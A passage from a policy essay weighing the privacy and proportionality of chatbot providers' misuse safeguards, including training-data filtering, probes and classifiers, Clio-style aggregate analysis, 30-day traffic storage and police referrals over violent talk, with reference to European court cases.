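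A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before publishing the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This protects privacy completely and still works when someone downloads the model. It is less suitable for cybersecurity in a general-purpose chatbot, because the same knowledge helps attackers exploit weaknesses and programmers fix them.

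Text classifiers could replace probes with little loss of protection, since Anthropic's cascade performed about as well in red-teaming without a probe. But they would not be clearly less intrusive, because a second model would have to read every exchange, whereas Anthropic's probe passes about one in 18 to that model. A probe's main advantage over a text classifier is lower cost.

Identity checks work best alongside scanning. A provider could let only verified security professionals do risky work, but it would need a detector to recognise risky requests. The checks would also exclude many students and independent researchers, and Anthropic's scheme adds storage and human review to the checks. Content scanning has an advantage when a criminal uses a stolen or resold account, because it does not depend on the user's identity.

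The best-known example of aggregate analysis is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system then groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and has a model describe the rest. Analysts read those descriptions instead of the conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation. Anthropic's staff had to trace the pattern back to the accounts to close them, so Clio protects privacy less when it is used for enforcement. Clio is also poorly suited to finding one person asking about nerve agents, because it discards small groups to hide individuals.

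### Blocking a weapons request and keeping no record

Suppose a probe is trained to detect only serious help with weapons that can kill many people. The provider blocks a reply if the probe's score is high and a second automated check agrees, and it stores neither the exchange nor the score. Preventing mass killing is about as strong an aim as a measure can have. The red-teaming results show that such a system makes misuse much harder, and courts do not require a suitable measure to be perfect. The system also passes the necessity step, because refusal training is not reliable enough and a text classifier would not be less intrusive.

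A parent whose question about bleach sets off the probe loses an answer, but nobody reads the question and no record can be used against the parent later. This use is therefore proportionate, as long as the target stays narrow and users know about the scan. A few people, such as chemistry students, would still get most of the false flags, so the provider should give them a way to report mistakes.

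Opponents of client-side scanning would object that this verdict relies on the provider's promise, because it could quietly start storing scores or scanning for something else. They would say a court should judge the system by what it makes possible as well as by its current settings. That argument was powerful against Apple's photo scan, which would have given Apple a new way to learn about customers' photos. It is weaker here because the chatbot provider can already read every conversation and could store or search it without a probe. Each new use would still need its own justification, and outsiders would need some way to find out about it.

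### Storing traffic for 30 days to find cyber campaigns

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule was meant to catch attacks that unfold over several days, which a system that keeps no record can miss. Stopping espionage and extortion is a legitimate aim, and storage can plausibly help. How much it helps is unclear, because Anthropic has not published how many campaigns it found only by reviewing stored text.

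The rule is hardest to justify as necessary. Anthropic has since let businesses keep the text in their own cloud accounts. If that works about as well, central storage is more intrusive than necessary for those customers. A provider could also keep only a count of flags for each account, and start storing text once an account has several. That would miss some campaigns, but most users' text would never be stored.

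Balancing also favours a narrower rule. The directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* covered records of communications without their content, whereas a chatbot provider stores the content. Thirty days is much shorter than two years, the provider is not the state, and many people want their chat history saved, but saving a conversation so that its author can return to it does not justify searching it for crimes. Storing everyone's conversations is therefore hard to defend without better evidence that it works. Storing only those from flagged accounts, with automated searches and firm deletion dates, would probably be proportionate.

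A defender of the broader rule would answer that nobody can know in advance which traffic to keep, so with targeted storage the evidence of an unflagged campaign is gone by the time anyone suspects an attack. This is a real weakness. The provider could support the broader rule by reporting how many campaigns it found by searching stored text and how far back it had to look. If a week was nearly always enough, it would have no good reason to keep the text for 30 days.

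The NCSC's findings also weaken the case for broad storage, because it said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Scanning may still be justified, since a chatbot provider cannot make other organisations fix their systems. But a government considering compulsory storage should compare it with putting the same effort into defence.

### Referring a user to the police over violent talk

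Of the three uses, referral has the most serious consequences, and no publicly known referral is known to have started with a probe. Protecting life is clearly a legitimate aim, and a warning can let the police act in time. The evidence that referrals work is mostly individual cases, because OpenAI has not published their outcomes.

Whether a referral is necessary depends on the threat. If someone writes that they have a gun and will kill a named person tonight, showing them a crisis line number is not an adequate substitute. If someone keeps returning to violent fantasies without a plan, the chatbot can end the conversation or encourage them to seek help, and the provider can watch for signs that the danger is growing. These steps intrude less than a referral, and the provider can still make one later.

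In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the police must take reasonable steps when they know, or should know, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. That standard sets when police must act, so a company may sometimes be justified in reporting a lesser risk. A referral is easiest to defend when a trained person has read the whole exchange and found a specific, credible and near threat. A referral based on a detector's score alone is disproportionate, because the score cannot distinguish a real plan from a fictional one.

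The families in Tumbler Ridge have good reason to reject a strict rule that a threat must be imminent before a company can refer it. Once a company has banned someone, it may not see the threat become imminent, just as OpenAI did not notice the attacker's second account. An early referral could have led to a conversation with the police or a mental health worker instead of an arrest. These are strong reasons to allow referrals before someone has set a date, at least where several trained reviewers agree that the danger is serious. They do not justify reporting everyone who writes about violence, because most of those people would never act.

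Reporting can also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts at all. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates in American states with and without laws that require therapists to act on patients' threats. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped confiding in their therapists or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single statistical study of therapy, and its result may not apply to chatbots. Nobody has measured whether police referrals make people less willing to tell a chatbot about violent thoughts, or whether telling a chatbot makes them less likely to act on those thoughts.
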